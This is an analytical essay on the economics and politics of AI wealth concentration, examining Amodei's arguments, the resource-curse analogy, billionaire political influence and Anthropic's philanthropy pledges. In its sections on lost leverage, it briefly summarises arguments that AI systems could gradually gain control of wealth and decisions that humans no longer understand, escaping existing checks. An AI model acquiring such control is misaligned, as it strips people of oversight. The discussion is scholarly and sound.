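In Amodei's example, AI replaces a quarter of $60 trillion in human labor, or $15 trillion in wages. AI companies collect $3 trillion of that, and the employers who buy their services save the other $12 trillion, four fifths of the total. Much of that saving reaches the public as lower prices if the employers compete with one another; otherwise their shareholders keep it.

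The footnote describes a single company with a 25% share, while the main text describes several industries. The difference is large, because four such companies supplying all the world's labor would together earn $12 trillion. Adding up the revenue of several industries can also count the same money twice, when an application company pays an AI company, which then pays a chip maker.

The next table treats $3 trillion as total customer spending and keeps Amodei's ratio of $10 of market value to $1 of revenue.

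| Share of human work that AI takes over | Price, compared with human labor | Revenue a year | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | $6 trillion | $60 trillion |
| 25% | 20% | $3 trillion | $30 trillion |
| 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion | $12 trillion |
| 25% | 5% | $0.75 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| 25% | 1% | $0.15 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

In the last row, AI does a quarter of the world's work, yet the combined value of all the companies supplying it only equals Anthropic's value at its stock market debut in November 2026. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). A price of 1% is plausible, given how quickly the cost of AI has fallen. But the table assumes that customers buy no more AI work when it gets cheaper, and Amodei thinks they almost certainly would buy more. If the elasticity of demand were 1, revenue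 would stay at $3 trillion however low the price went.

Profit would still fall, because a supplier that charges a quarter as much has to do four times the work to earn the same revenue. If investors pay 25 times profit, a company that keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit is worth ten times its revenue. If competition reduced the 40 cents to 10, the same $3 trillion of revenue would support a value of only $7.5 trillion. How much wealth AI concentrates therefore depends heavily on whether a few companies can keep rivals out. Amodei's example assumes, without argument, that at least one can hold a quarter of the market while charging well above its costs.

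Who owns the new wealth matters as much as the total. If the whole $30 trillion were new wealth and American households owned all of it in the same proportions as other stocks, the top 1% would receive about half, and their share of household wealth would rise from 32.5% to about 35%. If they owned 80% of the new companies, which seems possible when founders and early investors hold large stakes, their share would rise to 39%. Neither increase seems large enough to make society collapse, although wages would probably be falling at the same time. In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic simulations, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

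Trillion-dollar fortunes would also require concentrated ownership within companies. A founder would need more than 3% of a $30 trillion company to have $1 trillion. Musk owns a much larger share of SpaceX, but Anthropic's seven founders each own an average of a little over 1% of their company.

Great fortunes don't necessarily last. Levine's *why is oligarchy everywhere? (part 2)* traces Rockefeller's to some 200 descendants, who together had $8.5 billion, or 0.05% of GDP. The family had grown, and the economy had grown faster than the family's money. If GDP rose by 15% a year and a fortune by only 5%, the fortune would halve relative to GDP in under eight years. The owners of AI companies would be the exception, since AI would be increasing their wealth too. The Rockefellers also kept political influence after their fortune shrank relative to the economy. The descendants included Vice President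 Nelson Rockefeller and governors of three states.

### How citizens could lose their leverage

Amodei argues that very rich people can buy influence, and that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. A government that depends on its people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, and it can't ignore them entirely, because they can strike, refuse to pay taxes or refuse to fight. If AI did the work, those threats would be empty. Amodei gives this only a few sentences, saying that others have written about it, but he fears it is already starting to happen.

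In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. Some countries with great mineral wealth tend to be badly governed, a pattern political scientists call the "resource curse." A ruler who can live off oil has little need for a productive population, and so little reason to fund schools or share power. Drago and Laine argue that AI would give governments and companies everywhere the same incentive. Employers would first stop hiring junior staff, then replace more senior people. Once AI produced most of the income, those in charge would gain more by investing in data centers than in people, so they could neglect people without being malicious.

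*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human workers, officials, soldiers and artists. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, for example, and a tax office needs clerks who will carry out its policy. As AI takes over each role, that informal check disappears, even if the laws stay the same. The losses can also reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has reason to write rules that suit them, which helps them grow further, and AI-written media may persuade the public that this is normal.

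In *The Intelligence Curse*, a human elite ends up with power, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues think even the elite could lose control, because any company or country that insisted on slow human decisions would fall behind its competitors.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point against Amodei. He worries less about which people hold the wealth than about AI systems acquiring wealth and power. AI systems can't legally own property, but they could control it without owning it. If they ran companies and managed investments better than people could, owners would approve decisions they no longer understood. Shareholders already delegate a lot to managers, who sometimes enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, but auditors, courts and rival managers limit the damage. Those checks might fail if AI did those jobs too. Amodei discusses AI seizing power in a separate section of the essay,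 so in his economic argument he assumes that people will still own and control the machines.

### Evidence from oil states

Research on oil gives the leverage argument some support. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He found evidence that their governments used the money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. He also suggested that oil wealth doesn't move people into the kinds of work that lead them to demand a say in government.

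But countries with oil differ from others in many ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that becoming more reliant on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on the income reaching the state directly. Today most AI income goes to private companies, so the comparison with oil would best fit a country whose government owned the AI or relied on taxes from it.

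Most of this evidence also concerns dictatorships that survived rather than democracies that collapsed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Established institutions can evidently withstand a large income that depends little on most people's work. But Norway's government still needs its citizens as soldiers, nurses and taxpayers, so the country has never faced the full problem of a government that no longer needs its people's work or taxes.

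People can be essential to an economy and still have no political power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, and the economy would stop without them, but they have no vote. Enslaved people were essential to the economy of the American South and could not vote either. People can also have political power without doing much paid work. Politicians rarely dare to cut retired Americans' pensions, because older people vote in large numbers. Amodei's argument therefore also needs the premise that voting gives people power only as long as they could cause trouble if politicians ignored them.

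Historical evidence supports that link. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries mostly introduced very high taxes on the rich during the mass wars of the 20th century. People thought it fair for the wealthy to pay more when governments were conscripting ordinary men. Once armies relied on technology and needed fewer soldiers, people could still vote, but support for such taxes weakened and their votes gained them less.

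The American government still depends on working people for tax revenue. In fiscal 2024, individual income taxes provided about half of federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and corporate taxes roughly a tenth. This is a measurable sign that workers still have the leverage Amodei fears is disappearing. If labor's share of income fell sharply, the government would have to tax capital more or accept less revenue, and in either case it would have less reason to care whether people worked.

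### Whether redistribution would help

Amodei hopes that taxes and a revival of private giving can address job losses and concentrated power together. Zvi thinks there could be enough wealth for everyone to live in abundance, but that citizens would still lose their leverage: "I don't see any distribution of wealth changing that inevitability." Sending every citizen a check doesn't make a government depend on them any more than before, and a later government can stop the checks.

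Alaska is a small test of whether voters can protect a public payment. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half, and the state supreme court upheld his decision. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised full payments, but the state has mostly paid less than the old formula since. Voters had some influence, since the dividend survived, but they couldn't enforce the original terms.

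Zvi's objection is right about leverage that comes from work, but it is too sweeping if it means that the distribution of wealth has no effect on power. If a hundred million people in a country own shares in AI companies, rather than a thousand, many more people have votes at shareholder meetings and money for lawyers and campaigns. However, property depends on the state to enforce it, so spreading ownership would slow the loss of influence more than prevent it. Timing therefore matters, because citizens can bargain for durable rights more easily while the economy still depends on their work.

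### The political influence of the rich

The other half of Amodei's argument, that wealth brings influence over policy, does not depend on AI. In the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the views of different income groups with what the government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and organized interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy.

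Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien weakened the result in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). They found that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90% of the same questions. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page's affluent group was also the top tenth of earners, most of whom have far less wealth than Musk, so their data provide almost no evidence of what a few hundred billionaires can achieve on the issues they care about most.

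Billionaires can afford to try to influence politics. The research group OpenSecrets put total spending on the 2024 federal elections at about $16 billion, which is less than 2% of Musk's fortune in December 2026. The returns can also be large. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million opposing a proposed California tax on billionaires that could cost him $13 billion. That spending makes sense financially if it raises the chance of defeating the tax by just 0.8 percentage points.

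Political spending doesn't guarantee success. In 2025 Musk and groups he funded put more than $20 million into a race for Wisconsin's supreme court, and their candidate lost clearly. Money probably has more effect on rules that few voters follow than on a widely watched race. Owning something the government needs may bring more influence than spending on either. SpaceX launches American military satellites, which gives Musk a kind of access that no campaign donation does.

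### Data centers and the government

Amodei thinks data centers have already tied the interests of technology companies to those of the government. Data centers account for a substantial part of American economic growth, so the government has a political interest in the success of the companies that build them. The companies want permits, electricity and light regulation. He blames these ties for technology companies' reluctance to criticize the government and for the government's support of what he calls "extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI."

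Amodei clarifies in a footnote that AI has not yet made the economy much more productive. The growth comes from construction and equipment, which companies pay for because they expect AI to be profitable later. The economist James Hamilton broadly agrees in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and AI investment made a big contribution. But much of the equipment was imported, and GDP counts only domestic production, so the net contribution was smaller. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $70 million on imported servers, American GDP rises by $30 million.

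Politicians may care more about the gross figure, since share prices and construction jobs respond to it. Even so, Amodei doesn't show that data centers caused the policies he criticizes. An administration could oppose AI regulation because it dislikes regulation in general or fears losing to China, and executives could keep quiet because the government can punish them. These explanations predict much the same behavior as his. Companies also depend on governments, since a company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centers can't move them if a government turns hostile.

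### Anthropic's own conduct

Amodei's first remedy is that companies should "simply choose not to be part of it." He describes Anthropic as a policy actor, not a political one, meaning it supports or opposes particular measures whichever party proposes them. Many people warned him that this would bring unfavorable treatment. He replied in January that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in a year of speaking out.

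A rising valuation doesn't prove that candor did Anthropic no harm, and the warning soon came true. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. These limits follow the January essay, in which Amodei urges great caution about autonomous weapons and rejects domestic mass surveillance outright. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October.

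According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court, however, accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

The case fits Amodei's claim that companies have reason to fear criticizing the government. However, a critic could say that a company exercises private control over public policy when it restricts how an elected government uses its product, which is close to what Amodei warns about. Whether that criticism is fair depends partly on what the company demands. Refusing to help watch citizens protects their influence, whereas refusing in order to get a tax cut would not. But the public didn't choose Amodei to draw that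 line, and a different chief executive might draw it elsewhere.

Anthropic survived the dispute commercially. Canelakes reports that the company's share offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion. Amodei's belief that a company can defy the government and still prosper has held up so far, at least for one whose product is in great demand. A smaller supplier that relied mainly on the Pentagon might not have survived.

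Anthropic has also put money into politics, giving $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which Canelakes describes as a bipartisan group that advocates for AI safeguards. She classes the gift as policy spending instead of charity. The group works with affiliated committees that support candidates of both parties, so the money helps determine who gets elected. That is political in the ordinary sense, but it can still count as policy under Amodei's definition, because the test is a candidate's position on AI and not their party.

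He has a reasonable defense. Leading the Future, a rival campaign organization backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025 to support candidates who favor lighter regulation. If Anthropic alone had stayed out, that side would have faced even less opposition. But advising companies to "choose not to be part of it" is a weak remedy because each company has a reason to spend as long as its rivals do, and only a rule that binds all of them would change that. Anthropic's donation was also less than 0.003% of its value at the offering, so it or any of its competitors could easily spend a hundred times as much.

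Zvi criticizes Anthropic's political judgment more than its motives. He argues that the company has angered important people with statements that achieved little, and has stayed silent where speaking up would have helped and done it little harm. He also recalls that Anthropic argued for minimal, "surgical" regulation in opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he already considered surgical. Anthropic eventually said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, shortly before the governor vetoed it in 2024. Amodei calls for a healthier relationship between the industry and government, which Zvi says requires both sides to be willing.

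## Philanthropy and the founders' 80% pledge

Amodei also wants the rich to give away much more of their money, and writes that they "have an obligation to help solve" the problem of lost jobs. It saddens him that many of them, especially in technology, have adopted "a cynical and nihilistic attitude that philanthropy is inevitably fraudulent or useless." He cites the Gates Foundation, an American AIDS program, and the Gilded Age industrialists Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller to counter that attitude. He also notes that he and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

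### Skeptics in the technology industry

Amodei doesn't name the people he has in mind. The most outspoken is probably Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder, whose main target is the Giving Pledge. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the pledge in 2010 as a public promise by very rich people to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Angelo (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* that Thiel has encouraged signers to take their names off. Thiel calls the pledge an "Epstein-adjacent, fake Boomer club," alluding to Gates's meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

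Thiel's more serious argument is about who controls the donated money. *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating* (Coacci, 2025) reports that Thiel told Musk, who reportedly signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, that his money would go "to left-wing nonprofits that will be chosen by Bill Gates." Thiel calculated from Musk's chance of dying within a year that Musk was in effect giving Gates $1.4 billion. This is literally wrong, because signers choose their own causes. But a fortune too large to spend in one lifetime often ends up with a foundation, whose staff may not share the views of the person who earned it. Henry Ford II left the Ford Foundation's board in the 1970s with a similar complaint.

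In a 2022 TED interview, Musk said that giving money away is very hard for anyone who cares about doing good and not just appearing to, and that his companies already serve humanity. Marc Andreessen has complained that giving no longer earns the rich any goodwill. He points to the hostile reception of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's 2015 promise to give away 99% of their Facebook shares.

None of these men holds quite the view Amodei describes. Since 2011, Thiel has run a fellowship that gives young people $200,000 to skip college and build something, so he evidently thinks some giving is worthwhile. Amodei's description of the general mood has better support. The American Bazaar, citing the New York Times, reports that 113 families signed the Giving Pledge in its first five years, 72 in the next five and 43 in the five after that. Only four signed in 2024, though Angelo counts 14 in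 2025. According to The Free Press, the decline has no single cause, but some billionaires may have turned to political giving instead.

### Giving as private power

In *Just Giving* (2018), the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich raises a different objection, that large-scale giving is itself a form of unaccountable power. A company with a bad product loses customers, and a politician with a bad policy can lose an election, but a foundation that wastes its money or damages a school system with a fashionable reform still has its endowment the following year.

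The public also pays for part of each gift. A founder whose shares cost almost nothing owes up to 23.8% in federal tax on selling them but nothing on donating them, and can usually deduct some or all of their value from taxable income. If Anthropic's founders would otherwise have sold the $112 billion of shares they have pledged, the Treasury would forgo up to $27 billion in capital gains tax alone. Estates also avoid tax on what they leave to charity. Fowler (2026), in *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire*, calculates that leaving Buffett's fortune of more than $150 billion to foundations avoids as much as $60 billion in tax. His three children run the four foundations that receive it, so the family still decides where the money goes.

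The journalist Anand Giridharadas argues in *Winners Take All* (2018) that rich donors prefer to help in ways that leave their own position intact. They might pay for a training program while opposing higher taxes or stronger unions, and the gratitude they earn makes it harder for others to push for those changes.

This objection is more awkward for Amodei than Thiel's objection is, because it closely resembles his own worry that a few people could decide public questions with their money. A founder who gives $16 billion to causes of his choice gives up a great deal of consumption but still decides how the money is spent. However, keeping it would leave him with at least as much power and benefit nobody else. Amodei also supports higher taxes on people like himself, so he isn't offering charity as a substitute for taxes.

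Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations either, but he sees a much smaller role for them than Amodei does. He thinks they can justify their privileges by funding long experiments that companies find unprofitable and politicians find too slow, then letting voters decide whether to adopt the ones that work.

### The evidence that philanthropy works

Amodei credits private efforts like the Gates Foundation and public ones like PEPFAR with saving tens of millions of lives in poor countries. PEPFAR is the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which George W. Bush started in 2003 to pay for HIV treatment and prevention, mostly in Africa. The State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives. This is the US government's assessment of its own program, but outside research supports a very large effect. Bendavid and colleagues (2012) compared adult death rates in African countries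 that did and didn't receive intensive PEPFAR funding, and estimated that the program prevented about 740,000 deaths in nine countries between 2004 and 2008, before it reached its full size.

The Gates Foundation's contribution is harder to isolate because the foundation usually works alongside governments. It gave $750 million to help start Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Gavi estimates that it has prevented more than 17 million deaths, but governments provide most of its budget. Amodei's figure of "tens of millions" of lives saved is therefore reasonable for the two examples together, and they provide a lot of evidence against the view that all philanthropy is useless.

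PEPFAR is a government program, though, so it supports the case for public spending more than for private generosity. Such spending can also easily stop. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, which disrupted HIV treatment in many countries.

The essay's economic argument depends most on the claim that giving has created economic opportunity in rich countries, but the evidence for that claim is weaker, and Amodei gives no example. One of the Gates Foundation's largest American projects tried to improve students' results by evaluating teachers better and rewarding the good ones. It cost $575 million, of which the foundation paid $212 million, and the RAND Corporation concluded in 2018 that it had not improved students' results.

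Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, is a better example from a century ago. He helped pay for nearly 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South between 1914 and 1931. The economists Daniel Aaronson and Bhashkar Mazumder found that these schools accounted for a sizable part of the educational gains those children made. Rosenwald filled a gap governments had left, and the children grew up to enter an economy where employers wanted educated workers. If AI could do most jobs, more schooling might not help in the same way.

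### Carnegie and Rockefeller

Amodei writes that Carnegie and Rockefeller felt a strong obligation to a society that had contributed enormously to their success. This describes Carnegie well, since he argued in his *Gospel of Wealth* (1889) that the rich are only trustees of their surplus and should distribute it while they are alive to see the results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'*, reports that Carnegie gave away about $350 million over 18 years, roughly 90% of his fortune, and paid for 2,509 libraries. Rockefeller gave on a similar scale, but he was a devout Baptist who had donated part of his pay since his first job, and he said God had given him his money.

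Many of Carnegie's contemporaries were unimpressed by his philanthropy. In 1892 his company locked out union workers at its steel mill in Homestead, Pennsylvania, and sent in 300 armed guards. At least ten people died, the company broke the union, and wages fell. Carnegie later gave Homestead a library, and steelworkers on twelve-hour shifts asked when they would have time to read. William Jewett Tucker, a theologian who later became president of Dartmouth College, objected to Carnegie's essay in 1891. He thought it a grave mistake to try "to make charity do the work of justice," and asked why so much wealth had reached so few people.

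Rockefeller met the same suspicion. In 1905 the minister Washington Gladden urged a Congregational missionary board to refuse $100,000 of his "tainted money," although the board had asked for it. When Rockefeller sought a federal charter for a foundation, President Taft opposed it, and Congress never granted one, even after Rockefeller's advisers offered to let public officials veto the choice of trustees. New York State chartered the Rockefeller Foundation in 1913. The following year, guards and militiamen attacked a camp of miners striking against a Rockefeller-controlled coal company at Ludlow, Colorado, and about 20 people died, including 11 children. A federal commission then investigated whether foundations were extending industrialists' power into education and social policy, which is essentially Reich's objection.

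Rockefeller's and Carnegie's gifts did a great deal of good, but they did not fix the distribution of wealth. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to develop a yellow fever vaccine, and towns across America still use Carnegie's libraries. The highest estimate that Lichtenberg cites puts Carnegie's fortune at the equivalent of $500 billion today as a share of the economy. On that estimate, the 90% he gave away would be about four times the pledge by Anthropic's founders. Yet the richest 0.1% of Americans held nearly a quarter of household wealth in 1929, ten years after Carnegie's death. Their share fell substantially only after the Depression, the Second World War and much higher taxes.

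Carnegie and Rockefeller were unusually generous even in their own time. Cornelius Vanderbilt left about $100 million in 1877, having given roughly $1 million to Vanderbilt University. Comparing the most generous men of the Gilded Age with the average billionaire today makes the decline in public spirit look larger than it is.

### How far Giving Pledge signers have kept their promises

The Giving Pledge is the closest modern precedent for what Anthropic's founders have promised, and it is not legally binding either. Coacci summarizes a 2025 report by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research group that favors higher taxes on the rich. Of the 57 Americans or couples who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by almost 300%. Another 11 were no longer billionaires, mostly because they had lost wealth rather than given it away. Laura and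 John Arnold were the only living signers from 2010 who had fulfilled the pledge. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had fulfilled it before death.

These figures look worse than they are because the pledge allows bequests. A living signer hasn't broken it, and some of the other 14 may have met it through their wills. Taryn Jensen, the Giving Pledge's interim leader, told Angelo that many signers had already met their commitments. Buffett credits the Pledge with setting a new norm among the very rich, according to Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*.

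Even sincere donors' wealth often grows faster than they can give it away. A 300% increase over 15 years is nearly 10% a year, so the original signers would have had to give away almost a tenth of their wealth every year, on top of what they did give, to keep it from growing. Buffett has donated more than $60 billion since 2006, but his remaining shares gained value faster than he gave money away. He admitted in 2025 that the grand plans he had once considered "did not prove feasible." Fowler cites MacKenzie Scott, who has given away $26 billion unusually quickly and still has about $40 billion.

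Signing the Giving Pledge is also a poor guide to who gives. George Soros never signed it but has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). Coacci reports that all American billionaires together donated or promised $185 billion in a decade, about 3% of their combined wealth of $5.7 trillion.

The record suggests that many rich people who promise to give will give late, and that some will never give what they promised. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's founders, who are younger than most signers were and have promised a larger share.

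### The value of the founders' pledge

*Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026), published the day after Amodei's essay, cited a Forbes estimate that each of the seven founders had about $3.7 billion. That estimate used an old valuation of Anthropic, and the pledge's value has since risen with the company's share price. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, drew on the company's October filing for its stock market listing to report the founders' holdings, which total about 1.69 billion shares, or roughly 10% of Anthropic.

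| Date in 2026 | Basis for the estimate | All seven stakes | 80% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes, $3.7 billion each | $26 billion | $21 billion |
| March | Company valuation of $380 billion | $47 billion | $38 billion |
| May–June | Private sale at $58.90 a share | $99 billion | $79 billion |
| 18 November | Listing price of $83 | $140 billion | $112 billion |
| 23 November | Closing price of $87.64 | $148 billion | $118 billion |

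Each dollar on the share price adds about $1.35 billion to the pledge. Canelakes reports that the shares moved within a range of more than $30 in their first three days of trading, so any single estimate of the pledge's value goes out of date quickly. The estimates also use the founders' holdings on 30 September. The October filing said all seven founders might sell shares in the offering but left the number of shares blank.

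At $83 a share, the founders would keep about $28 billion after giving away 80%, or $4 billion each on average. That is slightly more than the entire fortune Forbes attributed to each of them in January, when Amodei announced the pledge. The gift would be exceptionally large, but it would still leave them far richer than almost anyone else.

### The terms of the pledge

In the essay, the pledge covers 80% of the founders' "wealth." The filing refers to 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic," according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. These amounts are nearly the same as long as almost everything the founders own is Anthropic stock. They could differ if a founder sold shares and invested the money elsewhere, because a pledge of equity might not cover gains on the new investments.

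Canelakes reports that the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They could give to charities directly, set up private foundations or use donor-advised funds. A donor who puts money in a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity, gets an immediate tax deduction and can then recommend grants from it, with no deadline for paying the money out.

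Cautious wording is normal in a document that investors can sue over, and Giving Pledge signers are no more bound than the founders are. But the founders could make a firmer commitment. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The founders could also transfer part of their shares to a nonprofit now and decide later which causes to support.

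Like many insiders after a listing, they have also agreed to a lockup, which prevents them from selling most of their shares for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026. It could end earlier, after the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results, and some shares may become available after about 180 days. The lack of large donations by December 2026 is therefore no evidence of bad faith, and late 2027 will be a better time to judge.

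Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has already given 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds. They were worth about $380 million at the listing price, a little over 2% of the amount he has pledged. He no longer owns them, but the filing doesn't show how much has reached working charities. According to Pollard, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children.

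People who study philanthropy disagree about whether the rest will follow. Inside Philanthropy editor David Callahan told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly or not at all in their early years, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually: "what else are you going to do with all the money?" The philosopher Émile Torres points to value drift, the weakening of people's commitments over time. Philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe," though he thinks the urgency people feel about AI could lead these donors to give faster.

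Amodei was writing for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about his own donations as early as 2010. Transformer reports that he and Jack Clark have publicly promised to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. This history makes them more likely than the average billionaire to keep the 80% pledge, but giving away 80% of a fortune is harder than giving away 10% of a salary.

### Giving away wealth but not power

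Amodei ends his discussion by saying that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power." The pledge covers only the wealth. Sataua explains that a special share, held by a company the founders own, gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A founder keeps a say in those votes by retaining 2% of the ordinary voting shares he or she held at the listing. The founders could therefore give away 98% of their stock, far more than they have promised, and still control most shareholder votes. Amodei also still votes the shares in his donor-advised funds.

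The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, is an important limit on the founders' control because it can appoint a majority of the board. The founders can also argue that they need control to stop other shareholders from putting profit ahead of safety, and a charity that needed money might well vote for profit. Even so, however much the founders donate, this arrangement leaves a handful of people in charge of a company that Amodei thinks could help reshape the whole economy.

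The gifts could even extend the founders' influence. Many people at Anthropic have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where each dollar does the most good and that has AI safety as one of its priorities. Some AI safety nonprofits examine Anthropic's own models. Transformer, whose main funder is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formed by Moskovitz and Tuna), reports that policies on such gifts vary. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, while several other groups have published no policy on gifts from employees. An evaluator whose budget depended on Anthropic shares would lose money if it published a finding that hurt the company, and this could affect which questions it chose to ask even if it were not corrupt.

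### The company's fund and employee giving

Press accounts sometimes combine the founders' pledge with two programs run by the company. The larger is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company as of June 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company might use the fund for large donations to nonprofits or for payments to "specific populations," such as workers affected by AI. The company rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

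The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 listing price. The first addition could therefore come at about $124.50 a share and would be worth more than $40 billion. This partly solves Buffett's problem of giving that can't keep up with a growing fortune, but the board doesn't have to make the additions.

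The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Anthropic says this allows it to switch between forms of giving. The shares therefore remain under Anthropic's control, and nobody outside the company benefits until the fund pays out. By late November there was no timetable for payouts. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test of such promises to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly."

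The other program matches employees' gifts. About half of the staff take part, and for every share an employee pledges, the company adds three for people with longer service and one for newer hires. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock at $95 a share, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching gifts. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money may then sit in donor-advised funds.

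| Promise | Source of the shares | Number of shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | Seven co-founders | 1.35 billion | $112 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | The company | 847 million | $70 billion |
| Employee pledges | About half of the staff | About 240 million | $20 billion |
| Matching gifts | The company | About 560 million | $46 billion |

Together these come to about $248 billion, or nearly 18% of the company. That roughly matches Anthropic's statement that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders' revocable pledge makes up almost half of the total. Every shareholder bears the cost of the company's contributions, so they are not a personal sacrifice by the founders, who own only a tenth of the stock.

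Anthropic has also made smaller commitments in cash, including $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Canelakes reports that the first $500,000 of the Bay Area money has gone to a food bank, a shelter and other local groups. Another $150 million will pay for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organizations will each receive $10,000 and free Claude credits. The program could give useful experience to the young workers whom Amodei expects AI to harm, but it also introduces hundreds of organizations to Claude.

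### What giving can do about the problem

The $112 billion pledge is very large by the standards of charity, since Americans gave $617 billion to all causes in 2025. PEPFAR spent about as much in its first two decades and, if the State Department's estimate is right, saved a life for about every $4,400. Equally good opportunities might be hard to find at that scale, but even at several times the cost per life, the pledge could save millions of people, which is enough to refute the view that philanthropy is useless.

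The sum looks very different when set against the economic problem in the essay.

| Way of dividing $112 billion | Amount for each person |
|---|---|
| One payment to every American adult | About $400 |
| An endowment that pays every adult 5% of its value a year | About $20 a year |
| One payment to each extra unemployed person in Anthropic's extreme scenario (14 million people) | About $8,000 |
| One payment to each extra unemployed person in its substantial scenario (1.4 million people) | About $80,000 |

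Private giving could do a lot for displaced workers if AI displaced relatively few people, but not in the extreme scenario, where labor's share of income falls by 14.8 percentage points in a $44.4 trillion economy. That drop shifts about $6.6 trillion a year from workers to owners. The pledge equals about six days of that shift, and all four of Anthropic's promises together equal two weeks. Most of the $6.6 trillion is income that workers fail to gain rather than a cut in their total pay, but replacing the income that office workers lose would still take about $4 trillion a year.

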